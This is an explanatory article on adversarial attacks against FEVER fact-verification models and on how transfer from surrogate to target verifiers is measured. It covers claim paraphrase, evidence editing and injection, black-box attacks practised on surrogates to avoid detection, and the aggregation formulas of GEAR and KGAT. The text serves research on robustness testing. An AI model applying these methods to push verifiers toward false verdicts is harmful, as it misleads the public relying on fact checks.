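# Transfer of adversarial attacks between fact-verification models that reason over evidence differently

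## Fact verification, adversarial text and what transfer means

Fact verification is the task of deciding whether written evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it. Journalists do this by hand. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, build systems that take a one-sentence claim, search a collection of documents and return a verdict with the sentences it is based on. The two main components are a retriever, which selects the evidence sentences, and a verifier, which reads the claim with those sentences and outputs the verdict.

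An adversarial attack on a fact-verification model deliberately alters the model's input text to produce a wrong verdict. The attack transfers if text altered to fool one model also fools another. Models differ in design, especially in how they combine several evidence sentences, so it is not obvious whether a weakness in one design also exists in another.

A simple example is the claim "Fox 2000 Pictures released the film Soul Food". *Answering while Summarizing* (2019), a paper on extracting evidence sentences, pairs it with a Wikipedia sentence that describes Soul Food as a 1997 American comedy-drama released by Fox 2000 Pictures. The verdict is "supported". It depends only on the evidence sentence, so it would not change if someone objected that 20th Century Fox distributed the film and Fox 2000 Pictures only produced it.

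### The FEVER dataset

The Soul Food claim comes from the FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) dataset. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, a survey by Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), reports that most studies that attack verifiers by altering claims use FEVER or its successor. A team of 50 annotators produced the dataset's 185,445 claims (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018, *FEVER*). Annotators first saw a sentence from the introduction of a popular page in a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia and wrote short claims about the page's subject. They then wrote altered versions of those claims by paraphrasing or negating them, making them more general or more specific, or replacing something in them with a similar or dissimilar thing. In a separate stage, annotators who knew the page but not the original sentence labeled each claim and selected the sentences that justified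 the label.

The three labels are Supported, Refuted and NotEnoughInfo. Thorne and colleagues avoided "true" and "false" because they did not consider Wikipedia the only source worth consulting.

Annotators had trouble distinguishing Refuted from NotEnoughInfo. Thorne (2022), in *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims*, gives the example of "Shakira is Canadian", which is contentious because a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer seems to refute it, yet a person can hold two citizenships. The guidelines therefore required more explicit evidence, such as a statement that Canada had denied her citizenship. Without it, the label should be NotEnoughInfo. Annotators also had to decide without using their own knowledge of the world. When five of them labelled the same claims, their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and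 1 is perfect agreement. Some FEVER verdicts are therefore open to dispute even without an adversarial attack.

Claims labelled NotEnoughInfo have no annotated evidence, so developers who train a verifier have to find stand-in sentences for them. Thorne and colleagues tried sentences from the Wikipedia page closest to the claim and sentences drawn at random. Some attacks on evidence remove the deciding words from a sentence that had settled the claim, and neither method gives the verifier examples of such sentences labelled NotEnoughInfo.

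A single sentence can settle most FEVER claims, like the one about Soul Food. In 16.82% of cases the annotators had to combine several sentences, and in 12.15% the evidence came from more than one page. The claim "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA" needs two pages, one that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that describes that county as the most populous in the country. A verifier that can only judge one sentence at a time cannot soundly reach this verdict. For the other five claims in six, the method of combining evidence matters less in principle, but it still matters in practice because the retriever normally returns several sentences and the verifier has to handle the irrelevant ones.

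### From claim to verdict

The original FEVER system works in three steps, and the retriever performs the first two. Document retrieval compares the words of the claim with the words of each Wikipedia page, giving more weight to rare words, and keeps the five closest pages. Sentence selection compares the claim with the sentences on those pages in the same way and again keeps five. The verifier then chooses a label based on the claim and the selected sentences. This last step is a form of textual entailment, the older problem of deciding whether one text follows from another, but a textual entailment model is given the right passage and a fact verification system has to find it.

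Word matching works well for the Soul Food claim, which names both the film and the company. It works less well for "Fiji's largest island is Kauai", an example from Thorne and colleagues. The sentence that refutes this claim describes Kauai as the oldest Hawaiian island, but the claim doesn't mention Hawaii.

*The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports that most entrants to the first public competition on the dataset kept the three steps, though some merged sentence selection with the verdict. Some entrants joined several evidence sentences into one string, while others processed each separately and pooled the results. Graph-based verifiers, which pass information between evidence sentences before giving a verdict, came later.

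Two measures of success are in common use. Label accuracy is the share of claims that receive the right label. The FEVER score also requires the right evidence. For each claim the annotators recorded one or more evidence sets, each a minimal group of sentences sufficient for the verdict, and the system must return at least one set in full. In the notation of Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, slightly simplified:

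Label accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷ = y]

FEVER score = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷ = y and (y = NotEnoughInfo or E ⊆ Ê for some evidence set E)]

Here N is the number of claims, y the correct label, ŷ the label the system gives and Ê the group of sentences it returns. The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

For example, the claim "Lily James has been on TV" has at least two evidence sets. One contains a single sentence, which mentions her role in the television series *Just William*. Another contains two sentences from different pages, one giving her a part in *Downton Abbey* and the other identifying *Downton Abbey* as a television drama. A system that answers Supported and returns the *Just William* sentence gets credit for both label accuracy and FEVER score. If it returns only the first *Downton Abbey* sentence, it gets credit for label accuracy but not for FEVER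 score.

The FEVER score can never exceed label accuracy under these formulas. The two are equal for a system that always answers NotEnoughInfo, since that label needs no evidence. Such a system scores 33.33% on both because the test set contains equal numbers of each label.

The FEVER score falls whether a reworded claim leads the retriever to the wrong page or causes the verifier to choose the wrong label despite good evidence, so the score alone doesn't show which component failed. To isolate the verifier, researchers can bypass the retriever and supply the annotated evidence directly, a set-up they call gold or oracle evidence. Without this check, if two systems with the same retriever both fail on a reworded claim, the cause may be the retriever rather than their verifiers.

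### Adversarial examples and changed facts

An adversarial example here mainly means a text altered so that the correct verdict stays the same but the model's verdict changes. The idea came from computer vision, where researchers found that changing pixel intensities too slightly for a person to notice could change what a model recognised in a picture. Thorne and Vlachos point out that text has no equivalent of these imperceptible changes. Words are discrete, and replacing even one can break the grammar or alter the meaning.

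Suppose someone rewrites the Soul Food claim as "Soul Food is a film that Fox 2000 Pictures released". The fact and the evidence are the same, so the right verdict is still Supported. If the verifier now outputs Refuted, it is wrong. Swapping two letters in "released" would also be a fair test, since any reader would still recognize the word.

Now suppose the editor leaves the claim alone and deletes Fox 2000 Pictures from the evidence sentence. The sentence still gives the year, country and genre, but not who released the film, so a verifier that switches from Supported to NotEnoughInfo is correct. If the editor instead replaces the name with another studio's, Supported is also wrong. The correct verdict might then be Refuted or, by the reasoning of the Shakira case, NotEnoughInfo, since two companies can share a release. Both edits are factual manipulation, and an experimenter who scores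 them against the old label will count correct answers as successful attacks.

Altered claims carry the same risk. Thorne and Vlachos use the false claim that Phillip D'Antoni directed the film *Bullitt*, when the evidence names Peter Yates as director and D'Antoni as producer. Rewriting the claim to say that D'Antoni "worked on" *Bullitt* would make it true. A verifier that then moved from Refuted to Supported would be right, even though the result would look like a successful attack. *AtomEval* (2026) addresses this problem by separating attacks that only change a model's prediction from attacks that also pass a validity check. It singles out rewrites that weaken, omit or change the scope of a factual constraint.

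Some researchers deliberately change a claim's correct verdict and update its label to match. Thorne and Vlachos turn the *Bullitt* claim into "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" and change the label from Refuted to Supported. They call this an adversarial instance, which is a broader use of the term than the one above. The test is fair because the label fits the new text, so a verifier that still answers Refuted is wrong. For this reason, Thorne's thesis requires an adversarial instance to be grammatical, correctly labelled and valid for the task. People who write instances by hand can usually meet these requirements. Software can paraphrase thousands of claims with less effort, but it can change a claim's meaning without anyone noticing.

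Liu and colleagues use "attack" even more broadly, to cover altered claims, evidence that an attacker edits or injects, and synthetic pairs of claim and evidence. This is reasonable from a security standpoint, because someone who gets a false verdict by rewriting a source page has misled the public even if the verifier read every word correctly. The remedy is different, though. Protecting the source or comparing it with others might have prevented the false verdict, but better reading would not have.

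The distinction matters even more for transfer. Two verifiers that both misclassify a claim after a harmless paraphrase share a weakness. But if both stop predicting Supported after an attack removes the deciding fact from the evidence, they may simply be using the evidence correctly. A third verifier that still predicts Supported could be the defective one, perhaps because it relies on the wording of the claim and makes little use of the evidence. A high transfer rate on manipulated evidence can therefore be a sign of competence, and a low rate does not prove robustness.

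### Surrogate, target and access

In a transfer attack, the attacker tries edits to a text until one model, the surrogate, changes its verdict, then submits the edited text to another model, the target, without further changes. The attack has transferred if the target gives a wrong verdict on a case it previously got right. The transfer rate measures how often this happens.

Attackers differ in what they can see of a model. With white-box access, they have its internal parameters and can calculate how a small change in the input would shift the output, and so find where an edit will do the most damage. With black-box access, they can only submit text and observe the response, which is a label, sometimes with probabilities. According to Liu and colleagues, most attacks on claims assume black-box access to the verdict stage. Such an attacker can query the target repeatedly, if its owner allows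 it, or practise on a surrogate model.

An attacker can use a surrogate model without access to its parameters. *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026), which attacks fact-checking systems built on large language models with web search, uses the commercial model GPT-4o-search-preview as its surrogate. The paper cites the model's strong performance, ease of deployment, speed and moderate cost.

Some attacks are written without a surrogate model. Thorne's thesis distinguishes attacks informed by a model's behaviour from attacks informed by the dataset, in which a researcher looks for common phrasings in the FEVER claims and writes rules to rephrase them. Running the rephrased claims through several systems shows whether a weakness is widespread. This is often loosely called transfer, but a transfer rate in the strict sense can't be calculated, because there is no first model whose failures could be tested on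 the others.

Transfer matters to attackers because they rarely have a copy of the system they want to deceive. A platform that checks claims automatically has little reason to publish its verifier and may notice thousands of near-identical queries. Attackers can avoid both problems by developing their attacks on a surrogate model trained on public data, provided that the attacks also work on the platform's verifier. Transfer also helps people who test verifiers locate faults. A weakness found in only one model calls for repairs to that model, whereas one found across many designs suggests a shared cause, such as their training data or underlying pretrained language model, that switching verifiers would not remove.

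Graph-based verifiers raise the practical question of whether combining evidence differently protects a model from attacks crafted against another verifier. An attack crafted against a model that judges one sentence at a time is not designed for one in which several sentences inform one another. In the second kind of model, intact sentences might compensate for a damaged one, or the damage might spread to them.

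## How verifiers combine several evidence sentences

A verifier may first combine its evidence sentences in the input, in a graph, or only when it merges separate verdicts. This choice affects how far the damage from one altered sentence spreads. The oldest designs below come from the 2018 FEVER competition, and the graph-based verifiers and their closest competitors date from 2019 to 2021. Newer fact-checking systems, including those that *DECEIVE-AFC* attacks, use large language models instead.

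*GEAR* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2019) includes a case study of the claim "Al Jardine is an American rhythm guitarist", for which the retriever returned five sentences. One describes Jardine as an American musician who co-founded the Beach Boys. Another gives his role as the band's rhythm guitarist but refers to him only as "he". Verifying the claim requires both sentences. Two more concern a solo album and the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame, and the fifth is about Ray Jardine, a rock climber.

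### Separate verdicts

All but the oldest of these verifiers start with an encoder, a pretrained language model such as BERT or its successor RoBERTa. The encoder turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on both the token and the tokens around it. Developers also place a marker at the start of the input and use its vector as a summary of the whole text. They then fine-tune the encoder, which means training it further on the verifier's task.

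Soleimani, Monz and Worring (2019), in *BERT for Evidence Retrieval and Claim Verification*, feed BERT the claim and one evidence sentence at a time. A final layer turns the summary vector into one of the three FEVER labels. A fixed rule then merges the labels for the five sentences. The verdict is Supported if any sentence supports the claim, Refuted if at least one sentence refutes it and none supports it, and NotEnoughInfo otherwise.

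An edit to one sentence can change only one of the five labels, but changing that label also changes the verdict if the sentence was the only one supporting the claim. One sentence mislabeled as supporting the claim outweighs four that refute it, whereas one mislabeled as refuting it has no effect as long as another sentence supports the claim. An edit to the claim can change all five labels because the claim is an input to all five runs.

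Zhou and colleagues built a similar verifier, BERT-Pair, as a baseline. They got the best results by keeping only the label for the sentence with the highest relevance score. An attacker who alters one of the other four sentences can't change the verdict unless the edit changes which sentence ranks first.

BERT-Pair also has a weakness on claims that need several sentences. In training, each evidence sentence carried the label of the whole claim. The sentence about Jardine's nationality would therefore count as Supported, although it doesn't mention a guitar. A verifier trained this way can learn to accept partial evidence.

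A small network can replace the rule. *UKP-Athene* (Hanselowski, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition entry built on ESIM, a pre-BERT network that aligns the words of the claim with those of an evidence sentence. ESIM runs once on each of five sentences and produces a vector each time, not a label. The system weights each vector by the similarity between the claim and the sentence, then takes the average and the maximum of the weighted vectors at each position. A three-layer network uses both results to output the verdict.

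With this design, label accuracy on the FEVER development set rose steadily from 60.03% with one evidence sentence to 68.49% with five. An altered sentence can affect the verdict through both the average and the maximum. The average covers five sentences, so the intact ones dilute the altered sentence's effect. In the maximum, one unusually large value from the altered sentence can replace the values from all the others.

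### One joined input

*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) describes concatenation, which joins all the evidence into one string, as a simple approach. Soleimani and colleagues note that the winning system in the 2018 competition concatenated the evidence and added information about numbers, word meanings and the retriever's relevance scores.

BERT-Concat, the second baseline of Zhou and colleagues, does the same with BERT. The evidence can take up to 240 tokens and the claim up to 16. BERT uses attention, which mixes the tokens' vectors according to learned weights, so each token's vector can include information from every other token. For the Jardine claim, the vector for "he" in one sentence can include information directly from the name in another.

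The same freedom lets an altered word affect every other token, including those in intact sentences. An edit can also affect other sentences through the length limit. Five sentences have 48 tokens each on average, so an edit that lengthens one sentence can push part of another past the limit. The claim appears only once, so an altered claim does not enter several separate encodings as it does in BERT-Pair.

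### GEAR

GEAR (Graph-based Evidence Aggregating and Reasoning) encodes each evidence sentence separately, then passes information between them. Zhou and colleagues argued that neither judging the sentences separately nor concatenating them adequately captured the logical relations between them.

The input is a claim and up to five sentences. A filter first drops any sentence whose relevance score falls below 0.001. BERT then encodes each remaining sentence together with the claim, and also encodes the claim alone:

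eᵢ = BERT(sentence i, claim)

c = BERT(claim)

Each eᵢ becomes the starting vector hᵢ of one node in a graph. Every node has a connection to every other node and to itself. For each pair of nodes, a small network computes how much node i should take from node j:

pᵢⱼ = W₁ ReLU(W₀ [hᵢ ; hⱼ])

αᵢⱼ = exp(pᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(pᵢₖ)

The semicolon joins two vectors end to end, W₀ and W₁ are tables of learned numbers, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second formula, known as softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The new vector of node i is the weighted sum of all the node vectors:

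hᵢ(new) = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

These three steps form one layer, and GEAR can repeat them. An aggregator then reduces the nodes to a single vector o. It can take the average or the maximum at each position, or use attention guided by the claim:

rⱼ = W₁′ ReLU(W₀′ [c ; hⱼ])

o = Σⱼ αⱼ hⱼ, where αⱼ = exp(rⱼ) / Σₖ exp(rₖ)

verdict = softmax(ReLU(W o + b))

W₀′, W₁′, W and b are again learned numbers. The output is a probability for each of the three labels. Zhou and colleagues chose one layer and the attention aggregator for their full system. In the Jardine case, all five nodes put most of their weight on the two sentences needed to judge the claim.

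If someone misspells "guitarist" in the evidence, the error directly changes only one vector, eᵢ. The first layer then spreads the error to the other nodes in proportion to αᵢⱼ. The edit also changes those weights, since pᵢⱼ depends on the altered vector. If the edit lowers the node's relevance weight, less of the error reaches its neighbours, but so does less of the information needed to check the claim. An edit to the claim changes all five node vectors, plus the vector c that guides the final aggregation.

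GEAR extracts its node vectors with the fine-tuned encoder from BERT-Pair, an older verifier that processes one evidence sentence at a time. When Zhou and colleagues tried BERT without fine-tuning, accuracy fell close to random guessing. An edit that causes BERT-Pair to misread a sentence therefore damages the corresponding node before any information moves between nodes.

### KGAT

*Fine-grained Fact Verification with Kernel Graph Attention Network* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) introduced KGAT, a graph-based verifier that compares individual tokens, whereas GEAR compares whole-sentence summaries. The graph is again fully connected. Each node holds the claim, one evidence sentence and the title of its Wikipedia page. For each node, the encoder returns a vector Hᵢ for every token and a summary vector z.

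To pass information from node q to node p, KGAT first builds a table of similarities between their tokens:

Mᵢⱼ = cos(Hᵢ(q), Hⱼ(p))

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. KGAT then summarises each row of the table with 21 Gaussian kernels. A kernel is a soft counter for similarities near a certain value μₖ, with a width δₖ:

Kₖ(Mᵢ) = log Σⱼ exp(−(Mᵢⱼ − μₖ)² / 2δₖ²)

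With a width of 0.1, for instance, a similarity exactly at μₖ adds 1 to the sum inside the logarithm, a similarity 0.1 away adds 0.61 and one 0.3 away adds only 0.01. Together, the kernels record how many close, moderate and weak matches each token has in the other node. A linear layer turns these counts into token weights αᵢ, and the message from q to p is the weighted sum of q's token vectors:

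αᵢ = softmaxᵢ(Linear(K₁(Mᵢ), …, K₂₁(Mᵢ)))

m(q→p) = Σᵢ αᵢ Hᵢ(q)

Node p combines the messages, with weights β from a small network that compares each message to p's own summary. It keeps that summary alongside the result and produces its own verdict:

β(q→p) = softmax over q of MLP([z(p) ; m(q→p)])

v(p) = [Σ β(q→p) m(q→p) ; z(p)], summed over all nodes q

P(y | p) = softmax(Linear(v(p)))

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, the small network, and y for a label. A second set of kernels decides how much each node's verdict counts. It compares the claim's tokens with the tokens of the sentence in the same node, averages the counts over the claim's tokens to get φ(p), and converts them to weights that add up to 1:

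P(p) = softmax over p of Linear(φ(p))

The final verdict is the weighted sum of the node verdicts:

P(y) = Σ P(y | p) P(p), summed over all nodes p

For the Jardine claim, the evidence sentence about the American musician doesn't name his instrument. Liu, Xiong and colleagues show that the edge kernels give high weight to "rhythm guitarist" in the other sentence, and some to "Al Jardine", which helps confirm that both sentences are about the same man. When they replaced the kernels with ordinary attention, the weights spread almost evenly over all the tokens.

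An altered evidence sentence can therefore affect KGAT's final verdict by changing its node's own verdict, the messages the node sends to its neighbours, or the node's weight in the final sum. Because the weights must add up to 1, any weight the altered node loses goes to the intact nodes, even if no message reaches them.

### A worked example with five nodes

An invented case shows the size of these effects. Suppose the key node has a weight of 0.6 and gives Supported a probability of 0.9. The other four nodes have a weight of 0.1 and a probability of 0.2 each. The final probability of Supported is

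0.6 × 0.9 + 4 × (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62

An attacker now edits the key sentence. Its weight drops to 0.2 and its probability to 0.3. The others share the remaining 0.8 of the weight and still give Supported a probability of 0.2:

0.2 × 0.3 + 4 × (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.06 + 0.16 = 0.22

Supported now loses, because the most probable of three labels always has a probability of at least one third. Lowering only the probability would have given 0.26. Lowering only the weight would have given 0.34, and Supported would then win only if the other two labels split the rest almost evenly. An attack can therefore do most of its damage by making the key sentence look irrelevant, even if the node's own verdict is still right.

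The outcome is different if a second sentence also settles the claim. Suppose it gives Supported a probability of 0.9 and its weight rises to 0.5 after the attack, while the three irrelevant nodes keep 0.1 each. The probability of Supported is then 0.06 + 0.45 + 0.06 = 0.57, so the verdict is still Supported. The graph can compensate in this way only if an intact sentence contains the same information as the attacked one.

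The example simplifies KGAT by holding the other nodes' probabilities at 0.2. In the real model, those probabilities depend on messages from the altered node and could rise or fall.

If the attacker edits the claim instead, all five nodes contain the edit. All five probabilities and weights can change, and the model has no unedited node to shift weight to. A claim edit isn't always more harmful than an evidence edit, because the encoder may handle a light paraphrase well in all five nodes, in which case the verdict stays the same. But if the encoder represents the new wording badly in one node, it is likely to do so in others.

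KGAT's strong focus on a few nodes helps it ignore a sentence about a rock climber, but it also makes much of the verdict depend on one sentence. Liu, Xiong and colleagues found that the sentence with the highest node weight covered nearly 80% of the correct evidence, whereas ordinary attention distributed the node weights almost evenly. With even weights, changing one node's verdict could shift the final probability by at most 0.2, compared with 0.6 in the example.

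### A different encoder and a design without a graph

In *Coreferential Reasoning Learning for Language Representation*, Ye, Lin and colleagues (2020) replaced only KGAT's encoder. Their encoder, CorefBERT, is a version of BERT with extra training on coreference, the use of different expressions for the same thing. They hid one occurrence of a repeated noun in a Wikipedia passage and trained the model to recover it by copying from the rest of the passage, while continuing BERT's usual training on guessing randomly hidden words.

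The effect of Ye and colleagues' coreference training on KGAT depended on the starting model. With the smaller BERT, test accuracy barely changed, from 72.81% to 72.88%. With the large version of RoBERTa, it rose from 74.07% to 75.96%. Ye and colleagues did not test KGAT with an encoder that had the additional training but not the copying exercise, so coreference may not explain the whole gain. They also note that their method ignores pronouns, so it doesn't directly train the link between "he" and Al Jardine.

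Using CorefBERT as the encoder does not change the paths through the graph. An altered evidence sentence still enters one node, and an altered claim still enters all of them. The size of the error at entry can change, because a different encoder may misread different edits.

Kruengkrai, Yamagishi and Wang (2021), in *A Multi-Level Attention Model for Evidence-Based Fact Checking*, questioned whether verifiers needed a graph at all. Their model, MLA, also encodes each of five sentences together with the claim, but it relies throughout on the general form of attention found inside BERT:

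attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / γ) V

Q holds the vectors that are looking for information, K the vectors to match against and V the vectors to mix, while γ is a scaling constant. MLA runs several such calculations in parallel, which its formulas abbreviate as MHA, for multi-head attention. It applies them in three stages:

G = H + MHA(H)

E = F + MHA(F)

a = MHA(Q = c, K = E, V = E)

H contains the token vectors of all five sentences in sequence, up to 640 vectors in total. The first stage gives every token access to every other token. F contains one summary vector per sentence, and the second stage mixes these. The third stage uses the claim vector c to gather relevant information from the five sentences, and a small network turns the result into a verdict.

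MLA also predicts the probability that each sentence is real evidence. In the last stage, it multiplies the sentence's contribution by 1 plus this probability. This can as much as double the contribution of a likely evidence sentence, while a sentence with a probability of zero keeps its original contribution.

In MLA, as in GEAR and KGAT, an altered sentence first affects only its own encoding. The change then reaches the other sentences at the first stage, token by token. The sentence's multiplier can also shrink if the edit makes it look less like evidence. An altered claim enters all five encodings and the vector c. Although MLA has no explicit graph, changes spread along much the same paths as in GEAR.

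### What the graph adds on unaltered text

The table shows how much a graph helps on ordinary claims, as background for asking whether it protects against attacks. It gives label accuracy on FEVER, in percent, for verifiers that use the smaller BERT and the sentence selection model of Hanselowski and colleagues. The figures come from Soleimani and colleagues; Liu, Xiong and colleagues; and Kruengkrai and colleagues.

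| Verifier | How it combines sentences | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soleimani and colleagues | Separate verdicts, fixed rule | 71.70 | 69.40 |
| BERT-Pair | Separate verdicts, most relevant sentence decides | 73.30 | 69.75 |
| BERT-Concat | One joined input | 73.67 | 71.01 |
| GEAR | Graph | 74.84 | 71.60 |
| KGAT | Graph with kernels | 75.51 | 72.48 |
| MLA | Attention without an explicit graph | 76.30 | Not reported |

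GEAR beats BERT-Concat by 1.17 percentage points on the development set, or about 234 of 19,998 claims, but by only 0.59 points on the test set. Switching the large RoBERTa version of KGAT to CorefBERT's training, with no change to the graph, produced a gain more than three times as large as GEAR's test-set lead.

Kruengkrai and colleagues also changed the training, giving more weight to the rarer labels and training evidence selection and verdict prediction together, so MLA's top ranking doesn't prove that a graph is useless. Removing the attention between sentence summaries from a stronger version of MLA lowered accuracy from 76.92% to 76.50%, and removing the attention between tokens lowered it to 76.30%. Communication between sentences therefore improves accuracy on FEVER as a whole, but only by about half a point.

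Graph layers would be expected to help more on claims that need several evidence sentences, so Zhou and colleagues tested GEAR on a harder subset of 7,870 development claims. With the attention aggregator, it scored 66.17% without graph layers and 67.44% with two. However, the subset includes all 6,666 NotEnoughInfo claims, on the grounds that a model must consider all the evidence to conclude that it is insufficient. Annotators had to combine sentences for only the other 1,204 claims. The experiment also compared GEAR with a version without graph layers, not with BERT-Concat, so it doesn't show that a graph handles such claims better than concatenation does.

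Liu, Xiong and colleagues found 1,960 claims that needed more than one evidence sentence, after excluding those labelled NotEnoughInfo. GEAR's label accuracy on these claims was 66.38% and KGAT's was 65.92%, so KGAT's finer comparison of tokens did not produce more correct labels. KGAT did have the higher FEVER score, 39.23% against 37.96%.

The gap between the two measures is more striking than the difference between the models. For more than a quarter of these claims, KGAT gave the right label without a complete set of annotated evidence. Some of the retrieved sentences may have been adequate substitutes that the annotators missed. In other cases, KGAT probably relied on partial evidence or on the wording of the claim. When the researchers supplied the correct evidence, KGAT's score rose to 85.15%, compared with 84.39% for the same graph with ordinary attention. Missing evidence therefore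 affected the score far more than the choice of attention did.

Shao, Cui and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion for question answering in *Is Graph Structure Necessary for Multi-hop Question Answering?* They used HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They rebuilt a model that links the people, places and other entities in a text in a graph, and then removed the graph. When they fine-tuned the encoder, removing the graph made almost no difference. The F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer and its supporting sentences, was 73.93 with the graph and 73.78 without it. When they kept the encoder fixed, the score fell from 63.75 to 59.76, but using two ordinary Transformer layers, the building blocks of BERT, recovered the whole loss.

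Their explanation also applies to GEAR and KGAT. A graph restricts which nodes can exchange information, but both models connect every node to every other. Their graph attention is therefore ordinary attention, and the graph carries no information about which sentences belong together. They differ from BERT-Concat in that they encode the sentences separately and combine them late.

GEAR falls between the two settings that Shao and colleagues tested. Its encoder had already learned the task from single pairs, but GEAR used it only to extract features for the graph. This may be why the graph layers still brought a small gain.

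*FACTKG*, a later dataset by Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), contains 108,674 claims that a system can check against DBpedia, a database of facts in the form of linked entities. On multi-hop claims, which require a chain of such links, GEAR scored 68.84% and BERT 70.06%. This result is not direct evidence against graphs, because BERT saw only the claim and no evidence, and GEAR differed from its original version. It read paths from the database instead of sentences, and Kim and colleagues had replaced its graph layers with a Transformer encoder, which they considered equivalent.

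They suggest that GEAR scored low on multi-hop claims because it had to search for the right path, and long chains with unnamed intermediate entities make it easy to retrieve the wrong facts. Over all types of claim, GEAR was well ahead of BERT, with 77.65% against 65.20%. The multi-hop result therefore reflects the harm done by bad evidence more than the use of graphs. BERT scored 70% on these claims without seeing any evidence, which shows that a model can sometimes guess the verdict from the claim alone.

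## How transfer is measured

Testing whether an attack crafted against BERT-Pair also works on a second model, such as GEAR or KGAT, requires four verdicts per claim, because both models must judge the original and the altered text. Papers condense these verdicts into one percentage in different ways, so two papers that both report "transferability" may have measured different things.

### One experiment, several rates

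Suppose the surrogate and the target both give the right verdict on 820 unaltered claims. An attacker edits each claim, trying to make the surrogate err, and then submits the edited claims to the target.

| | Target errs | Target still right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate errs | 205 | 205 | 410 |
| Surrogate still right | 41 | 369 | 410 |
| Total | 246 | 574 | 820 |

Let n be the 820 claims, a the surrogate's errors, b the target's errors and c the claims on which both err. Then:

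Transfer rate = c / a = 205 / 410 = 50%

Joint success = c / n = 205 / 820 = 25%

Target error after attack = b / n = 246 / 820 = 30%

Retained drop = (b / n) / (a / n) = 30% / 50% = 60%

If an attacker tests all 820 edits on the surrogate and submits only those that work on it, half of the submitted edits will succeed, which is a transfer rate of 50%. If the attacker submits all 820 without testing them, 30% will succeed.

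*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines the transfer rate as a conditional probability. In slightly simplified notation:

T(S → G) = P[ G(x′) ≠ y | S(x) = G(x) = y and S(x′) ≠ y ]

S is the surrogate, G the target, x the original text, x′ the altered text and y the correct verdict. The bar means "given that". The paper uses this conditional probability instead of a joint probability because joint success also depends on how accurate the two models are and how well the attack works on the surrogate. Suppose a second attack fools the surrogate on 615 of the 820 claims and also fools the target on 246 of those. Compared with the first attack, joint success rises from 25% to 30%, but the transfer rate falls from 50% to 40%.

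Definitions also differ in what counts as fooling a model. For an attack that aims at a particular wrong answer, *TRS* (2021) counts the attack as transferred only if both models are right before it and both give that wrong answer after it. If the attacker wants a refuted claim to be labelled Supported and the target model switches to NotEnoughInfo, the model has made an error, but the attack has not transferred under this definition.

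*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) calls the "fooling rate" the most popular measure. It is the number of examples that fool both models divided by the number that fool the surrogate. This matches the transfer rate, except that the formula doesn't require the target model to have been correct before the attack.

*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) uses a much looser definition, in which transferability is 1 minus the target's accuracy on the adversarial examples. Suppose the 820 claims came from a set of 1,000, and the target was already wrong on 130 of the other 180. If it stays wrong on those 130 and the attack makes it misclassify 15 of the remaining 50, its errors total 246 + 130 + 15 = 391, which gives a transferability of 39.1%. The same formula gives 13% on the original claims.

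The retained drop is useful when a paper reports only accuracies, because it doesn't require knowing which claims each model got wrong. However, it doesn't show how many errors the two models share. With 410 surrogate errors and 246 target errors, the models could both be wrong on anywhere from 0 to 246 of the same claims, so the transfer rate could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. If both models started out right on the same claims, the retained drop is an upper limit on the transfer rate.

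### A matrix of surrogates and targets

With several models, researchers can use each in turn as the surrogate and arrange the results in a matrix. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that ranks words by their effect on a model's output and replaces the most important ones with synonyms. The paper includes a matrix for BERT and two older networks, InferSent and ESIM, on SNLI, a textual entailment dataset. Each figure is the target's accuracy, in percent, on altered text that fooled the surrogate.

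| Surrogate | Target: InferSent | Target: ESIM | Target: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | – | 62.7 | 67.7 |
| ESIM | 49.4 | – | 59.3 |
| BERT | 58.2 | 54.6 | – |

An attack transfers well if text crafted against one model causes a high error rate in another. Text crafted against ESIM made InferSent err 50.6% of the time, but text crafted against InferSent made ESIM err only 37.3% of the time. Transfer can therefore be stronger in one direction than the other, and an average for the pair would hide this.

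Surrogates are easiest to compare within a column, where the target stays the same. The paper concludes that attacks crafted against BERT, the most accurate of the models, transferred better than the rest. The ESIM column supports this, but in the InferSent column the attacks crafted against ESIM were more effective than those crafted against BERT. InferSent was right on only 84.3% of the unaltered test pairs, so some of its errors in the matrix may not be caused by the attack.

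The diagonal of a transfer matrix, where surrogate and target are the same model, shows whether the researchers kept only successful attacks. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) reports that BERT had 0.0% accuracy on text crafted against it, so the test contained only successful attacks. ESIM classified 65.1% of the same texts correctly. If researchers also keep the failed attacks, the diagonal shows how often the surrogate withstood the attack, and the other cells show the target's error rate on all attacks instead of the transfer rate.

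A matrix for fact verification would need more than one verifier of each design. With only one graph-based verifier and one concatenation verifier, a difference between them could come from their encoders or training rather than their designs.

### Random edits as a control

In the invented experiment, the target erred on 50% of the claims that had fooled the surrogate and on only 10% of the others, so the two models tend to fail on the same claims. This could be because the attack found a weakness they share, or because those 410 claims were fragile and almost any edit would have made the target err.

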